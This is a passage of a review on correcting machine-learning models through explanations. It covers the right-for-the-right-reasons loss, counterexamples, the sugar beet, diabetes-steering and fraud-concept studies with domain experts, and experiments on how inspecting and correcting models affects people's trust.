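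Training changes the model gradually, however. One step of gradient descent from the left-hand model, with a step size of 1, lowers w₂ from 2 to 1.65, as intended, but also lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.98, although the expert has no objection to the shadow. This happens because the penalty also shrinks as p moves towards 0.5, so the network can reduce it by lowering its confidence in a right answer. The first term has the opposite effect, and the conflict between the two weakens as w₂ approaches zero.

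This makes the size of λ₁ important. Researchers usually choose such a constant by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data. Ross and colleagues warn that this can fail because the held-out data may contain the same confounder. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are roughly similar in size, and found that being off by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is far too large, the network ignores the labels and does no better than guessing.

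A correction can require few marks. To switch the network from the corners to the top row of the coloured images, Ross and colleagues had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough. In a related experiment, penalising every pixel except the corners brought the network to 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without any marks. But penalising all the other pixels requires an expert who already knows the whole rule, which is much more than knowing that one feature is wrong.

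### Other ways to enter a correction

Schramowski and colleagues adapted the loss so that it can penalise gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses to make its maps, instead of at individual pixels. They also describe HINT, a method by Selvaraju and colleagues that takes the opposite approach to Ross and colleagues by training the network to use a region the person has marked as right. This requires more knowledge from the expert. For example, a plant scientist may be certain that the background of a leaf photograph is irrelevant without knowing which part of the leaf shows an early infection. Schramowski and colleagues think that removing wrong reasons may be the better option in such cases.

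If the expert can't mark anything in advance, the software can offer a choice of models. Ross and colleagues trained a network, then trained a second with a penalty on the features that had the largest gradients in the first, and repeated the process. This produced a series of networks that used different evidence, from which an expert can pick the most sensible one. On the handwritten digits with grey squares, the second network recovered the accuracy lost to the squares. Some later networks relied on the squares again, so the expert would still have to look at each one.

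Corrections can also apply to rules, as in the method of Popordanoska and colleagues, or to concepts. *Editable XAI* (2026) works towards explanations that both the person and the AI can edit, and cites earlier work that adjusts models through Boolean rules (conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not"). In a concept-based model, the network first estimates named concepts, such as "has stripes", and then predicts the label from them, so an expert can correct a concept directly. However, the estimate for "has stripes" may also carry other information about the picture, and the final prediction can depend on that information.

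### Tests with simulated corrections

Teso and Kersting used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, to compare counterexamples with the loss. They put a four-by-four-pixel patch in a random corner of every picture. The patch's shade indicated the class only in the training pictures, as with the grey squares on the handwritten digits.

| | No corrections | 1 copy per picture | 3 copies | 5 copies | "Right reasons" loss |
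|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97.8% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Test accuracy | 48.2% | 82.1% | 85.1% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Adding one copy of each picture, with the patch randomised, removed most of the damage. Adding more copies helped slightly and made the network perform as well as the one corrected through the loss, but it required a much larger training set. Training accuracy fell in every corrected version, as expected when a network stops using a shortcut that works only in training.

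These figures are closer to an upper limit than to what an expert would achieve. The researchers simulated the corrections, which were always right and covered the whole patch in every training picture. The test had no rounds, so nobody had to notice the patch in an explanation first. The table also has no column for a network trained on pictures without patches, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining error comes from the patch and how much from the difficulty of the task. Ross and colleagues included such a baseline in their test with handwritten digits, where the loss restored accuracy to the level of a network that had never seen the grey squares.

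Schramowski and colleagues used the same loss on the watermarked horses, where test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The test photographs came from the same collection, so using the watermark could still help, and a better model can score lower on such a test. Suppose the test has 100 horse photographs, 40 of them watermarked. One model recognises all 40 by the watermark and 42 of the other 60 by the animal, scoring 82. A corrected model ignores watermarks and recognises 78% of horses of either kind, scoring 78. On 100 new photographs without watermarks, the first model would get 70 right and the corrected one 78. Testing the real networks on horses with the watermark removed could show whether something like this happened, much as Schramowski and colleagues tested sugar beet leaves with the background replaced.

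Tao and Shokri are more sceptical of the loss. They argue that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach a network the right ones, since it may switch to another wrong one. They add that the gradients of the two main terms can point in different directions, as they did for w₁ in the example above, and leave the network stuck at a poor compromise. Their method avoids this conflict by alternating between two steps. The first trains the whole network on labels. The second feeds it a picture with everything outside the relevant region blanked out and trains only one added layer, so that the features from the full picture come to resemble those from the blanked one.

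To test this, they trained 30 networks for each method on the simple foxes and cats described earlier, then measured their accuracy on bare triangles and circles. With training sets of 50 to 1,000 pictures, divided equally between the classes, the gradient penalty changed average accuracy by between −2 and +3 points compared with labels alone, while the two-step method raised it by 7 to 19 points. This was a test of learning from few examples, so it is weaker evidence about removing a known confounder from a large dataset. For that problem, Tao and Shokri think it simpler and more effective to delete the confounder and train on clean data. This is a fair point about watermarks, but Ross and colleagues had already given a reason for caution. People's marks can be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the network use a marked feature if it really helps, whereas deletion does not.

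### Better explanations without a better model

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested directly whether a model that gives better explanations has also changed what it relies on. They pasted the clothes from Fashion-MNIST onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three confounders: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background that tended to go with the class, or a colour cast over the whole picture. In the training data, the confounder matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the pictures. Because they had built the pictures, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the object and used this outline as perfect feedback, without involving any experts.

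They compared four training objectives:

| Objective | How training uses the outline of the object |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Also trains on copies that show only the object, with the correct label |
| Uncertainty | Also trains on copies with the object covered, and penalises confident answers |
| Invariance | Penalises attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | Rewards attribution that matches the outline |

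The first two change the training data, as CAIPI does, but they blank out whole regions instead of varying one component. Invariance is close to the loss of Ross and colleagues, and Alignment resembles HINT.

Changing the data raised accuracy on test pictures with randomly assigned confounders by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and nearly all the reliable gains came from Sufficiency. Invariance and Alignment raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but they improved the explanations far more. They increased the share of attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency increased it only modestly. An expert who judged the retrained networks by their heatmaps would probably have picked a method that improved accuracy less.

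The researchers also tested the networks on pictures containing only the object and pictures containing only the confounder. A network that no longer relies on the shortcut should do well on the first kind and badly on the second. Sufficiency produced the clearest shift toward this result, mainly for the coloured square and for backgrounds that strongly matched the class. Invariance and Alignment produced smaller, less regular shifts. When a network became less dependent on the confounder, its accuracy on pictures that still had the misleading pattern often stayed flat or fell, as in the invented horse example.

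The choice of explanation method offers another clue. Invariance and Alignment trained the networks on a single kind of attribution, the plain input gradient. Dembinsky and colleagues then explained the finished networks with six methods. The improvement carried over well to two other gradient-based methods but was weaker and less consistent with LIME, SHAP and a method that covers up parts of the picture. If the networks had stopped using the confounder altogether, one would expect all six methods to show the improvement.

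A gradient can improve in this way because it measures only the effect of tiny changes. Imagine a network that answers "sandal" whenever the shade of the patch is above 100. At a shade of 180, a tiny change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the patch looks irrelevant, even though changing the shade to 50 would change the answer. Real networks are less abrupt, but Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the boundary between classes. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) adds that attribution methods can give opposite scores for two inputs that look identical, which makes the scores an unreliable signal to train on. It proposes making the explanations more robust during training.

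The result seems to conflict with the earlier Fashion-MNIST test, in which the loss did as well as counterexamples. The difference may come from how each study measured attribution. Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient itself, so the network has to become less sensitive to the marked pixels. Dembinsky and colleagues penalise the share of attribution outside the object. If the patch has a gradient of 3 and the object a gradient of 1, the patch has 75% of the attribution. Raising the object's gradient to 9 cuts the patch's share to 25%, but the network is still as sensitive to the patch as before.

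The penalty may also have been too weak. The unscaled Invariance term was sometimes only a hundredth of the size of the ordinary loss, and the researchers multiplied it by at most 1. They reply that even small multipliers changed the explanations and larger ones then added little, but larger multipliers might still have had more effect on the model's behaviour. The size of the gains is also in some doubt. According to the main text, the researchers chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the test pictures with random confounders, which they also used to measure the headline gains. According to the appendix, they tuned on separate validation pictures. If the main text is right, the gains are somewhat optimistic for all four objectives, though this alone would hardly explain why the two kinds differ so much.

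Tests of whether the new explanations were faithful were also inconclusive. The researchers covered pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded when the prediction changed. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, the Sufficiency objective made the network more accurate and more reliant on the object, but all six explanation methods became less faithful by this measure. In the coloured-square experiment, combining all four objectives improved the network's accuracy, its reliance on the object and the look of its explanations, but faithfulness still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the explanation had shifted towards the object more than the network's reliance had. The uncorrected network's explanation could score well on the same measure by highlighting the square, because the network was using the square to make its predictions.

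A corrected explanation therefore does not prove that the model has been corrected. Testing what the model does gives better evidence, for example by pasting a watermark onto the picture of the Ferrari. The test only requires altering the suspected feature, and a picture's tint is as easy to alter as a mark in its corner. Correcting the fault can be much harder. A colour cast covers the object as well as the background, so an expert has no separate region to mark as irrelevant, and none of the four objectives dealt with it reliably.

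## What happens when domain experts do the correcting

Most of the corrections described so far came from software that already had a record of which pixels or words were irrelevant. Experts have limited time, usually know little about the model, and can be wrong about their own subject. Few studies have involved experts, and those that did tested only parts of the correction process. A plant physiologist supplied one rule, healthcare workers edited training data, and fraud analysts named the reasons for their own decisions.

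### The sugar beet study

The fungus *Cercospora beticola* causes the most destructive leaf disease of sugar beet. Schramowski and colleagues wanted a network that could tell infected leaves from healthy ones. They sprayed young plants with spores and punched two-centimetre discs from the leaves 9, 14 and 19 days later. They laid the discs on a nutrient gel and imaged each one on five consecutive days. Untreated plants supplied the healthy discs. The team collected 2,410 images, 1,906 of them from sprayed plants. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

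The hyperspectral camera measured the light from every pixel at many wavelengths, including some in the infrared. The researchers made an ordinary colour version of each image by keeping only three of the wavelengths, and they trained separate networks on the two versions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of healthy leaves and the share of infected leaves that a network gets right, so guessing scores 50% even though most of the leaves were infected. The hyperspectral network scored 99% and the colour network 89%.

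The researchers put all five images of each disc into either the training data or the test data, so a network could not do well by memorising individual discs. This precaution did not stop a network from using the gel, which was in every image. The hyperspectral network's Grad-CAM heatmaps covered large areas of healthy leaves, but for infected leaves they lay on the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel was a real clue to infection, because it reflected light differently under infected leaves than under healthy ones. But a field of sugar beet has no gel, so the clue is useless outside the laboratory.

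A plant physiologist examined the predictions and heatmaps and decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this rule into a mask for each image that marked everything except the leaf as irrelevant, then retrained the network with their version of the "right for the right reasons" loss. They describe the interaction as simulated. The physiologist supplied one rule for the whole dataset rather than correcting a series of explanations in dialogue with the model.

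After retraining, the heatmaps highlighted the leaves and often the spots themselves. This is weak evidence, partly because the researchers had set the penalty's strength by looking at the heatmaps. They had no test images without gel, so they replaced the background of the existing images in two ways.

| Test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
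| Background replaced with the average of the gel regions | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole training images | 50% | 82% |

In the last row, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still recognised most leaves, so the correction had changed what the network relied on as well as what its heatmaps looked like. The corrected network also lost 8 and 13 percentage points when the background changed. It may still have used the gel a little, or a perfectly uniform background, which it had never seen in training, may make any image harder to classify.

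The same rule did not fully work on the colour images. The researchers tried penalties from 0.1 to 1,000, but none produced acceptable heatmaps in every run. The colour network kept using some of the background, and its accuracy was 87%. They explain that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that the colour images do not contain, so the colour network had less information to use in place of the background. When an expert rules out a bad reason, the network can learn a good one only if the data contain it.

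### Healthcare workers who edited the training data

The largest body of work with experts concerns a system that predicts type 2 diabetes. In *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2024) report a total of 174 healthcare experts across three studies. The model learned from eight measurements, such as glucose, blood pressure and age, for each of 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people.

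The participants saw explanations of the whole model and its data, and then changed the data. They could not strike out part of an explanation, as XIL users can. In manual mode, they could drop a measurement or set limits for it, for example to exclude patients over 80. In automated mode, they chose from a list of data problems, such as extreme values or too few diabetic patients, and the software applied a standard repair. It then retrained the model and updated the accuracy and explanations on screen.

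Medical knowledge could help with this task. Many measurements in the records are zero, and one participant suspected that the zeros came from a fault in the system rather than from the patients. Someone who measures blood pressure every day knows that zero can't be a real reading.

The first study, *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), compared three sets of explanations. One described the training data, showing the spread of each measurement and a score for data quality. Another described the model, showing its main decision rules and SHAP scores for the eight measurements. The third combined the two. The 70 participants were nurses, paramedics, healthcare assistants and trainees from a university network in Slovenia. All had cared for diabetes patients, and 63 were under 30. They had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy above 80% and could use both modes.

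With the combined explanations, 16 of 18 participants succeeded, and they reached significantly higher accuracy than the other groups. The paper gives success rates of 59% for the 25 people who saw only the data and 40% for the 27 who saw only the model. These percentages don't fit the group sizes, but they would fit 16 of 27 and 10 of 25, so two of the figures are probably swapped. Either way, 26 of these 52 participants succeeded. People who used the combined explanations also reported a heavier workload.

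The second study consisted of interviews with 30 more people from the same faculty, who had five minutes to explore the system. Sixteen found that explanations of the model alone were not enough, or saw nothing in them to act on. One saw the accuracy rise after a change and said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher".

The third study, *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025), compared the two modes using 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics, some still in training, recruited through an online platform for paid participants. Half worked manually and half with the automated repairs, for ten minutes each. In the manual group, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% in the automated group. On average, 71% of the manual group's attempts raised the accuracy, compared with 51% of the automated group's. However,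 manual work took more clicks, and some manual participants made the model worse.

The participants also answered questions about how the system worked, before and after the task. Scores rose significantly in the manual group (p = 0.019) but not in the automated group (p = 0.093). However, Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' gains (p = 0.68), so the results don't show that hands-on work teaches people more about the model.

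The gains in accuracy in the first study may be overstated, because participants could try as many changes as they liked in the time allowed, watch the test accuracy after each one, and keep the best. With so few records, some changes will look good by luck. If a fifth of the records were set aside for testing, a single patient would change the accuracy by 0.65 percentage points. A fairer test would measure the final model on patients who had not counted towards the accuracy shown to participants.

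None of the three studies had a comparison group without medical training. People who knew nothing about diabetes might also have improved the model by moving sliders and watching the score. Bhattacharya and colleagues state that participants with more experience in their field were more effective in manual mode. This would suggest that expertise mattered, but their overview gives no figures for it.

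The task also has a different goal from XIL. The sugar beet network lost four points of test accuracy when it stopped using the gel. A nurse who removed a similar confounder from the diabetes data would have seen the score fall, and her instructions were to go back to whichever version scored highest. The studies show that healthcare workers can raise a model's score within a quarter of an hour, but they weren't designed to test whether these workers can find a confounder.

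### Fraud analysts and twelve concepts

*Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) describes JOEL, a neural network that checks online payments for fraud and is designed to explain its decisions in terms its users already use. JOEL estimates whether each of twelve concepts applies, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history", and bases its decision on the layer that produces these estimates. The concepts are shown to the analyst as the explanation, and she can reply with the ones she thinks apply.

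Training such a network takes far more labelled payments than analysts could supply, so the researchers labelled 9.3 million payments automatically, using 300 associations between concepts and the rules of an existing fraud system. Three in-house fraud analysts then reviewed 1,561 payments and recorded their decisions and the concepts behind them. The researchers used 1,000 of the reviewed payments to retrain the network and the other 561 to test it.

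A score called AUC measured how well the network's concepts matched the analysts'. For "suspicious email", AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a payment an analyst labelled that way than to one she did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Concept | Before the analysts' feedback | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP address | 0.48 | 0.72 |
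| Suspicious payment | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| High-speed ordering | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Eight of the twelve concepts improved, and the other four (the last four rows) got worse. Balayan and colleagues report that the average rose from 0.54 to 0.61, though the twelve scores they list average 0.53 and 0.60. More than half of the total gain came from "suspicious items".

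On payments labelled by the rules, the network had scored 0.85 for the concept "suspicious items", but on payments labelled by the analysts it scored 0.29, much worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that the term covered different things in the rules and in the analysts' labels, and that the feedback taught the network the analysts' meaning. The analysts' payments may have been harder cases, but difficulty alone would push a score towards 0.5, not far below it.

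All three concepts that describe honest customers still scored below 0.5 after the feedback. The old rules mostly covered signs of fraud, so the network started with poor information about signs of honesty. The researchers also suspect that the three analysts understood the concepts differently, though they did not measure how often the analysts agreed.

The paper gives no figure for how well the network detected fraud after the feedback, so the network's explanations may have moved closer to the analysts' reasons without its decisions improving. The analysts' reasons are also an imperfect standard, since their accuracy was between 60% and 64% in a small check before they saw any explanations. The researchers required at least 50% to take part.

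### The corrections people give

A training procedure can rarely use an expert's remark directly. *Perspectives on incorporating expert feedback into model updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes feedback about the domain, such as the physiologist's rule about the background, from feedback about single cases, such as the concepts an analyst picks for one payment. In either case, somebody has to decide how to turn the feedback into a change to the data, the loss or the model's parameters.

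In their example, an official wants projects that serve more people to have a better chance of funding. An engineer could add training cases that follow this pattern, penalise the model whenever it breaks the pattern, or allow only models that cannot break it. These changes are technically different, and the official has no say in the choice unless someone explains it. Chen and colleagues found that researchers working on such methods seldom ask non-technical experts for feedback.

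Lay people have given more feedback than experts. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) let people teach a model by labelling cases while it showed explanations of its predictions. Ghai (2023), in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, describes these teachers as crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Their comments on the explanations were incremental, incomplete, imprecise and varied. For a hypothetical model that predicts income, one worker might say that age should count a bit less, without saying how much less or whether the other weights are right. Another might say that education matters only for office jobs.

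Neither CAIPI nor the loss function of Ross and colleagues provides a way to express either remark, since both only let the expert mark a feature as irrelevant or leave it alone. For "a bit less", one could enter 0.5 instead of 1 in the loss function's mask, which would cut the penalty to a quarter because the value is squared. But nobody could easily tell the worker how much this would change a prediction. The remark about office jobs concerns two features together, and a mask of single features cannot express that.

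EluciDebug, the hockey and baseball program that Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues tested, let lay users make finer corrections by changing how much a word counted. The results suggest that such corrections are most useful when labels are scarce, as they usually are when only a specialist can supply them. But almost anyone can tell hockey from baseball, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well specialists would do.

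Showing people the model's answer can also reduce the quality of their feedback. Ghai and colleagues found an anchoring effect: teachers' judgements moved towards the model's. This is a particular problem in a correction loop, because a teacher who has adopted the model's mistake will confirm it, and the mistake will then enter the training data as a human label. Ghai and colleagues also found that explanations added to teachers' mental workload, and that people reacted to the explanations differently depending on their knowledge of the task and experience with AI.

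### What a wrong correction does

The two invented pneumonia models from the earlier loss example can also show the effect of an expert's mistake. One relies mostly on a portable scanner and the other on a lung shadow. The table gives the total loss for each mark the expert might make.

| Feature marked as irrelevant | Loss of the model that relies on the scanner | Loss of the model that relies on the shadow |
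|---|---|---|
| Scanner (correct) | 0.3768 | 0.0495 |
| Shadow (mistaken) | 0.1310 | 0.7869 |

Training reduces the loss, so the mistaken mark pushes the network towards using the scanner as strongly as the correct one pushes it away. The labels don't correct the mistake here because both models fit them equally well. If the data also contained patients with a shadow but no portable scan, a network that stopped using the shadow would get some of them wrong, and the first term of the loss would rise. A mistaken mark therefore does the most damage when two reasons fit the labels equally well, which is also when a correct mark is most useful.

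An expert can easily make a mistake when correcting a model that has found something the expert does not know about. The corrected sugar beet network recognised infected leaves that had no visible spots, and about half of the infected samples had none. Suppose the physiologist had given a stricter rule and allowed only the spots as a reason, since people recognise the disease by them. A network that followed this rule perfectly would have called all the infected samples without spots healthy. Even with every other leaf right, its balanced accuracy would have been about 75% instead of 95%. Schramowski and colleagues avoided this by ruling out only what the physiologist was sure about.

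A fall in test accuracy doesn't show that the expert has removed something useful, since removing a confounder can also lower accuracy. But if the corrected model does worse than the original on new data, such as leaves from a field or patients from another hospital, the expert has probably made that mistake.

There is more evidence about sparse feedback than about wrong feedback. The methods of Ross and colleagues and of Popordanoska and colleagues mostly held up in the earlier tests when few images were marked or the supervisor often missed the worst rule, but the feedback in those tests was only incomplete. In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues listed the effect of false or even malicious feedback as an open question.

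An answer for one method may not hold for others. In *A typology for exploring the mitigation of shortcut behaviour*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2023) brought XIL methods into a common scheme, compared them on a set of benchmarks, and found "remarkable differences" between them on individual tasks. How the methods work suggests that mistakes would also affect them differently. Many correct cases can outweigh a mistaken counterexample, which is just one more labelled case, but a mistaken rule like the one about spots enters the mask of every image and leaves no correct cases to outweigh it.

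### Expert time and disagreement

Specialists are expensive, and the studies differ in how much of their time they used. The physiologist made one decision, a rule that the researchers then applied to thousands of images. The fraud analysts reviewed 1,561 payments one at a time. At two minutes each (an invented figure), the work would take 52 hours, for a gain in eight concepts and a loss in four. Reviewing payments is the analysts' job anyway, though, so the only extra work may have been ticking the concepts. Chen and colleagues doubt that lawyers or regulators would have time to label the large datasets that some deep networks need, and mention observing experts at work as an alternative.

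A rule saves the expert work only if the software can apply it without further help. Software can find a leaf disc on gel fairly easily, but the relevant part of a chest X-ray is harder to mark and may be in a different place in each patient, so a radiologist might have to draw every mask by hand. Schramowski and colleagues note that collecting corrections to explanations can take a lot of time, and that nobody knows how many a model will need before it is acceptable.

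Asking several experts reduces the risk of relying on one person's mistake, but experts disagree. In the diabetes interviews, one participant said that doctors who specialise in hormones might consider insulin important, while nurses do not. Insulin was one of the model's eight measurements, and anyone could remove it in manual mode. A nurse and a specialist could therefore have produced different models from the same data, each in line with what its maker knew.

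Six of the ten participants who had seen only explanations of the model worried that a wrong change to the data would lead to poor predictions. Four of all 30 participants wanted colleagues to review changes or make them as a group. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend such a review and a way to return to any earlier version of the model. Balayan and colleagues suggest filtering feedback by whether several analysts agree on it, but neither group tested its proposal.

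Requiring agreement also has drawbacks. If two analysts must review every payment, they can review only half as many in the same hours. A vote also favours what most of the group already believes, so two nurses would outvote the hormone specialist on insulin even if she were right. It would be safer to keep both versions of the model and compare them on new patients, with and without insulin, before deciding whose correction to accept.

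## What inspecting and correcting does to trust

An expert who has inspected and corrected a model still has to decide how far to rely on it. Schramowski and colleagues expected correction to help her decide, because she can watch the model's reasons change in response to her feedback. But handling one mistake after another could also give her a worse impression of the model than it deserves. The main experiments on correction and trust used lay people, while in the studies of clinicians, participants saw explanations but could not correct anything.

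### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Reliance is what they do, such as accepting a diagnosis or letting a program act for them. Trust is calibrated if people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, so measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right.

Suppose a model reads 80 of 100 scans correctly, and two radiologists each follow its advice on 80 scans. The first follows 64 of the 80 correct readings and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. She accepts 80% of both kinds, so she can't tell them apart. The second follows 76 of the correct readings and 4 of the wrong ones. They rely on the model equally often and might give the same answers on a questionnaire, but only the second has well-calibrated trust.

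Some researchers also ask people to estimate how accurate a system is, and can then compare the estimate with the true figure. This measure is simpler, but it doesn't show whether people can spot individual mistakes.

### Seeing wrong reasons for right answers

Schramowski and colleagues studied stated trust in an online survey of 106 people, recruited through Facebook and a forum for computer science students in Darmstadt. For an artificial task, the researchers told participants that a three-by-three grid of black or white pixels was positive if its two top corners were white. Participants then saw 30 grids, each with an answer from a supposed AI and the right answer from a knowledgeable annotator. The researchers made 50% of the AI's first ten answers right, 70% of the next ten, and all of the last ten.

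Thirty-three people saw only these answers. The others also saw red dots on the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. For 36 of them, the dots settled on the two top corners, which matched the right rule. For the other 37, the dots settled on the two pixels at the top right, which matched a wrong rule.

After every ten pictures, participants rated the statement "I trust that the AI has learned the correct rule for classifying such images". Agreement rose significantly among people who saw no explanations and among those who saw right ones. It didn't rise significantly among those who saw wrong explanations, although the AI's last ten answers were all correct. In a longer questionnaire at the end, this group also reported less trust than either of the others (p = 0.0016 against no explanations, p = 0.0003 against right ones). Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people do not forgive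 wrong explanations of right predictions. The final questionnaire showed no significant difference between right explanations and none, so the evidence that wrong explanations reduce trust is stronger than the evidence that right ones increase it.

Participants had good reason to distrust the AI if the dots faithfully showed which pixels it used. A model that checked only the two pixels at the top right would give the wrong answer on a quarter of all possible pictures. But it would have only about a 6% chance of getting ten random pictures in a row right, so participants also had some reason to doubt the dots. They seem to have given the explanation more weight than the AI's recent answers. Doing the same with a real model could mislead an expert, since some common explanation methods don't faithfully show how a model reaches its answers.

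The task needed no specialist knowledge, and the participants watched without correcting anything. The survey therefore tested how seeing explanations affects stated trust, not how correcting them does.

### Correcting boxes and correcting words

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment on correction with 153 online workers. Over three rounds, participants reviewed 90 photographs and said whether a supposed AI had correctly drawn boxes around the human faces. In 18 photographs, it had missed a face or boxed something else. About half of the participants also had to fix the mistakes by deleting and drawing boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from this between rounds.

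In fact, the researchers had drawn the boxes by hand, and no system learned from the corrections. Depending on the group, accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80%, or fell from 90% to 70%. The researchers expected people who made corrections to trust the system more if it improved and less if it did not, since people in human teams lose trust in a leader who ignores their input. But those who made corrections reported less trust and gave lower estimates of accuracy whether the true accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes better when they have had to work on them.

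However, unlike the others, the people who fixed boxes believed the system was learning from them, and they also did more work on the errors. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, separated these two differences in a new version of the experiment. Some participants only judged the boxes, while others also fixed them. Within each group, some heard that the system would learn from their answers and others that only researchers would receive them. The system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. The data for two of the four combinations came from the 2020 experiment, so this was not an independent repeat.

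Two further experiments used a simple classifier that predicted whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook, and listed the five words that contributed most to its answer. It was right 80% of the time. The researchers had given it faults that people could notice, such as treating "hardware" as a sign of history. One group of participants only reviewed its output, while another corrected the predictions and rated the words. A third group also replaced the list with the five words they considered most relevant. As before, the system only appeared to learn. Experiment 2 used online workers, while Experiment 3 used computing students and varied the order of the passages.

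The table shows the results, with effect sizes in brackets. An effect size is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that is associated with the factor, so 0.05 means about 5%.

| Experiment | Participants | What they corrected | Effect on estimated accuracy | Effect on stated trust | Perceived accuracy over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 153 | Boxes | Lower (0.035) | Lower (0.049) | Depended on the true accuracy, which varied |
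| 2026, Experiment 1 | 107 | Boxes | Not significant (p = 0.050) | Not significant | Fell (0.022) |
| 2026, Experiment 2 | 144 | Predictions and words | Not significant (p = 0.389) | Not significant (p = 0.431) | Rose (0.166) |
| 2026, Experiment 3 | 94 | Predictions and words | Not significant (p = 0.422) | Not significant (p = 0.226) | Rose (0.045) |

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, correcting objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the tests in Experiment 1 don't support this. Fixing boxes had a significant effect only on a final question about whether the system had changed. People who had fixed boxes answered more negatively than those who had only judged them (effect size 0.037). The evidence that correcting lowers stated trust therefore comes from the 2020 experiment. Experiment 1 doesn't refute that earlier result, because it had fewer participants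 and could easily have missed an effect of that size.

Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any measure, but the belief may have been weak. People who had heard that the system was learning agreed only slightly that it used their feedback correctly, with an average rating of 4.71 out of 7, where 4 is neutral.

### Why the two tasks might differ

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between boxes and words to how objective the corrections are. A face is either in the picture or not, so fixing a box feels like correcting a faulty system's mistakes. Which five words best identify a history passage is partly a matter of opinion, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system one's own view. In support, they cite earlier studies in which people preferred systems they could adjust and were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if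 they could modify it slightly.

This account is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the experiments didn't test it directly. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as that the word list was an explanation, while the boxes were part of the answer. Someone who can see why a classifier made a mistake may judge it less harshly, whether or not the correction is a matter of opinion.

People in the box task also had extra work only when the system was wrong, while people in the word task could revise the list even when the prediction was right. If trust falls because people remember the cases they worked on, the word task should lower it less, since the system was right in most of those cases. This explanation would fit the results even if opinion played no part. Researchers could test it by having people redraw every box, including the right ones, or replace words only when the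 prediction is wrong.

The apparent difference between the two experiments may also not be real. A significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the effects differ. Judging from the published test, the type of feedback accounted for about 3% of the variation in stated trust in Experiment 3, compared with 5% in the 2020 experiment. The 3% figure doesn't show whether correcting raised or lowered trust, but it is too close to 5% to support a firm conclusion that the experiments differ.

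The changes in participants' opinions over time are harder to dismiss. In the box experiment where accuracy stayed constant, participants thought the system was getting worse, and in both text experiments they thought it was getting better. This happened in every group, so correcting the system can't be the whole explanation. Even people who gave the text classifier no feedback, and had no reason to think it was learning, believed it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants gradually accepted the system's way of reasoning.

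An expert who corrects a model over several rounds of reading its explanations may believe that her corrections are working when the model has not changed at all. This could be a bigger problem than a small loss of trust. Her final estimate of the model's accuracy could still be good. If participants raised their estimate from 65% (an invented number) to 80%, they ended up with the right figure even though they were wrong to think the model had improved.

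### Noticing when a correction has made things worse

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people could tell if their corrections had helped. They had 280 online participants train an agent, a program that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play and marked the moves they would have made differently. The software responded by selecting, from a set of agents trained in advance, one that agreed best with the corrections so far.

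In a comparison group that had to accept every update, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards. The other three groups could choose between the old and new agents after watching both play. One group saw them on the board it had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where their scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse on average, people who saw the board they had just corrected chose the better agent only 42% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw the board with the biggest difference. The researchers had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse, but the warning alone was not enough to prevent these mistakes. Yet the people who saw the board they had just corrected gave their demonstrations the highest rating for showing how feedback had changed the agent.

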